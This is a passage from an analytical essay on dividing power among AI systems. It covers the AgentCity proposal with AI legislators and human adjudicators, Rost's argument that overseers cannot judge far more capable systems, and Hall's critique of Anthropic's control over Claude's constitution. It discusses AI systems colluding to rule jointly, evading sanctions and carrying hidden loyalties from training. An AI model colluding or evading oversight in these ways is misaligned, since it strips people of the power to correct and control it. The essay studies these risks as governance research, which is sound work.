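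One weakness of the constitutional comparison is that American checks work partly because politicians find it hard to collude. They misunderstand one another, leak secrets and break promises. AI systems could share much more detailed information and negotiate in seconds. They might then check one another while jointly ruling everyone else, as Venice's nobles did.

However, Yudkowsky's bargain may be hard to reach. One system cannot easily confirm that the code it has seen is the code the other is running. Current AI systems also have no clearly written goal that another system could read. These obstacles might give people time to use competing systems to design better safeguards, though nobody knows how long the obstacles would last.

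### A three-branch government for AI agents

In the meantime, people could keep one branch for themselves. Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose this in *AgentCity* for AI agents with different owners. The agents write the rules for each task, ordinary software carries them out, and people judge disputes. The rules are programs on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter in secret. The software therefore does exactly what the rules allow, and anyone can read them.

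Any agent can propose a rule with the support of five sponsors, and at least 60 per cent of agents must take part in the vote. A program then compares the rule with founding laws that only people can change. Software can freeze suspicious work immediately, but a panel of at least five people decides whether to lift the freeze and whom to punish. Penalties fall on an agent's owner, who must put down a deposit.

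This arrangement makes AI systems the legislature and people the court. In the weapons-ban authority, AI systems could propose detailed limits on equipment, and human judges would decide whether the operations arm had applied them fairly. The software between the two would have no ambitions and could not join a conspiracy.

The design depends heavily on its human adjudicators. Ruan and Zhang assume that enough of them are competent and act in good faith, and warn that the process otherwise becomes a "rubber stamp". Adjudicators put down deposits, and no one linked to an agent in a dispute may judge it. If a project is worth $7 million and each of seven adjudicators has deposited $1 million, bribing five of them would cost at least $5 million. But control of the world's only enforcement arm would be worth far more than any deposit.

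Ruan and Zhang also acknowledge that at least one branch must remain honest, and that a corrupt model supplier could affect every agent using its model. They planned tests with up to 1,000 agents, but the adjudicators are simulations that follow fixed rules, so the tests cannot show whether people would adjudicate well. Ruan's employer, the NetX Foundation, has a commercial interest in the approach, since *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) builds a similar system around NetX's blockchain and digital token.

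### When overseers cannot judge the system

Even honest adjudicators may be unable to judge an AI system far more capable than they are. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* why this would weaken several checks at once. An institution is accountable if overseers can see what it does (transparency), make it justify its decisions (answerability), and impose consequences (sanctions).

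Rost compares this with a central bank, where one check can fail while the others continue to work. The bank may reveal little about how it chose an interest rate, but legislators can question its governor and assess the answers with help from their own economists. Legislators can also see whether inflation is on target and replace the bank's leaders if it is not.

All three checks require overseers to judge what the system does, which they cannot do if it is vastly more capable than they are. Its records are of little use if nobody can follow them, and overseers cannot tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one. They therefore don't know when to impose a sanction, and the system may be able to evade it anyway. The three checks then tend to fail together, just as AI reviewers do when they find the same cases hard.

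Rost analysed a single AI system with a limited mandate and assumed it was at least trying to do its job. He notes that parts of the analysis would change if several systems with different goals checked one another. In the dispute over the vaccine plant, a rival system might point a human judge to one delivery record that disproves the operations arm's case. The judge could check that record without understanding everything else. But this works only if the rival tries to expose the mistake, so it depends on the systems not colluding.

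### Who trains the branches?

AI branches with different goals and limited communication between them could still be controlled by one person or group. Whoever trains all of them could make the tribunal's system more lenient towards the operations arm without changing the authority's rules. Whoever controls their computers or electricity could switch off a branch that resisted.

AI companies already have this kind of power over their own models. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andy Hall objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the constitution for its model, Claude, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. Anthropic could also retrain Claude to believe that whatever the company does is ethical. Hall compares this to the rule of Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century Prussian king whose enlightened values did not bind his successors.

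Anthropic has tried to address the danger. In its constitution, the company tells Claude to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including "by Anthropic itself", and to remain open to human correction, which requires Anthropic to keep the ability to retrain the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough for companies like his. The company also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, although the trust's powers can be amended.

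Hall credits Anthropic for discussing the problem in public, but he wants a check that the company cannot remove. As a first step, he suggests an outside board of five to seven people with access to safety tests and internal discussions. The board could delay a model's release for 90 days, by its own vote or after a petition from employees.

Anthropic also has competitors, customers and governments that can put pressure on it. The people who trained a global authority's systems might face no such pressure, so the authority would have to divide their work as well. Each branch could have its own developers, computers and power supply. As with the drones, each update could also need another branch's approval. This would let people correct a faulty system without giving any one team control over every branch's systems. But if every team started from the same company's model, a loyalty hidden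 in that model could end up in every branch.
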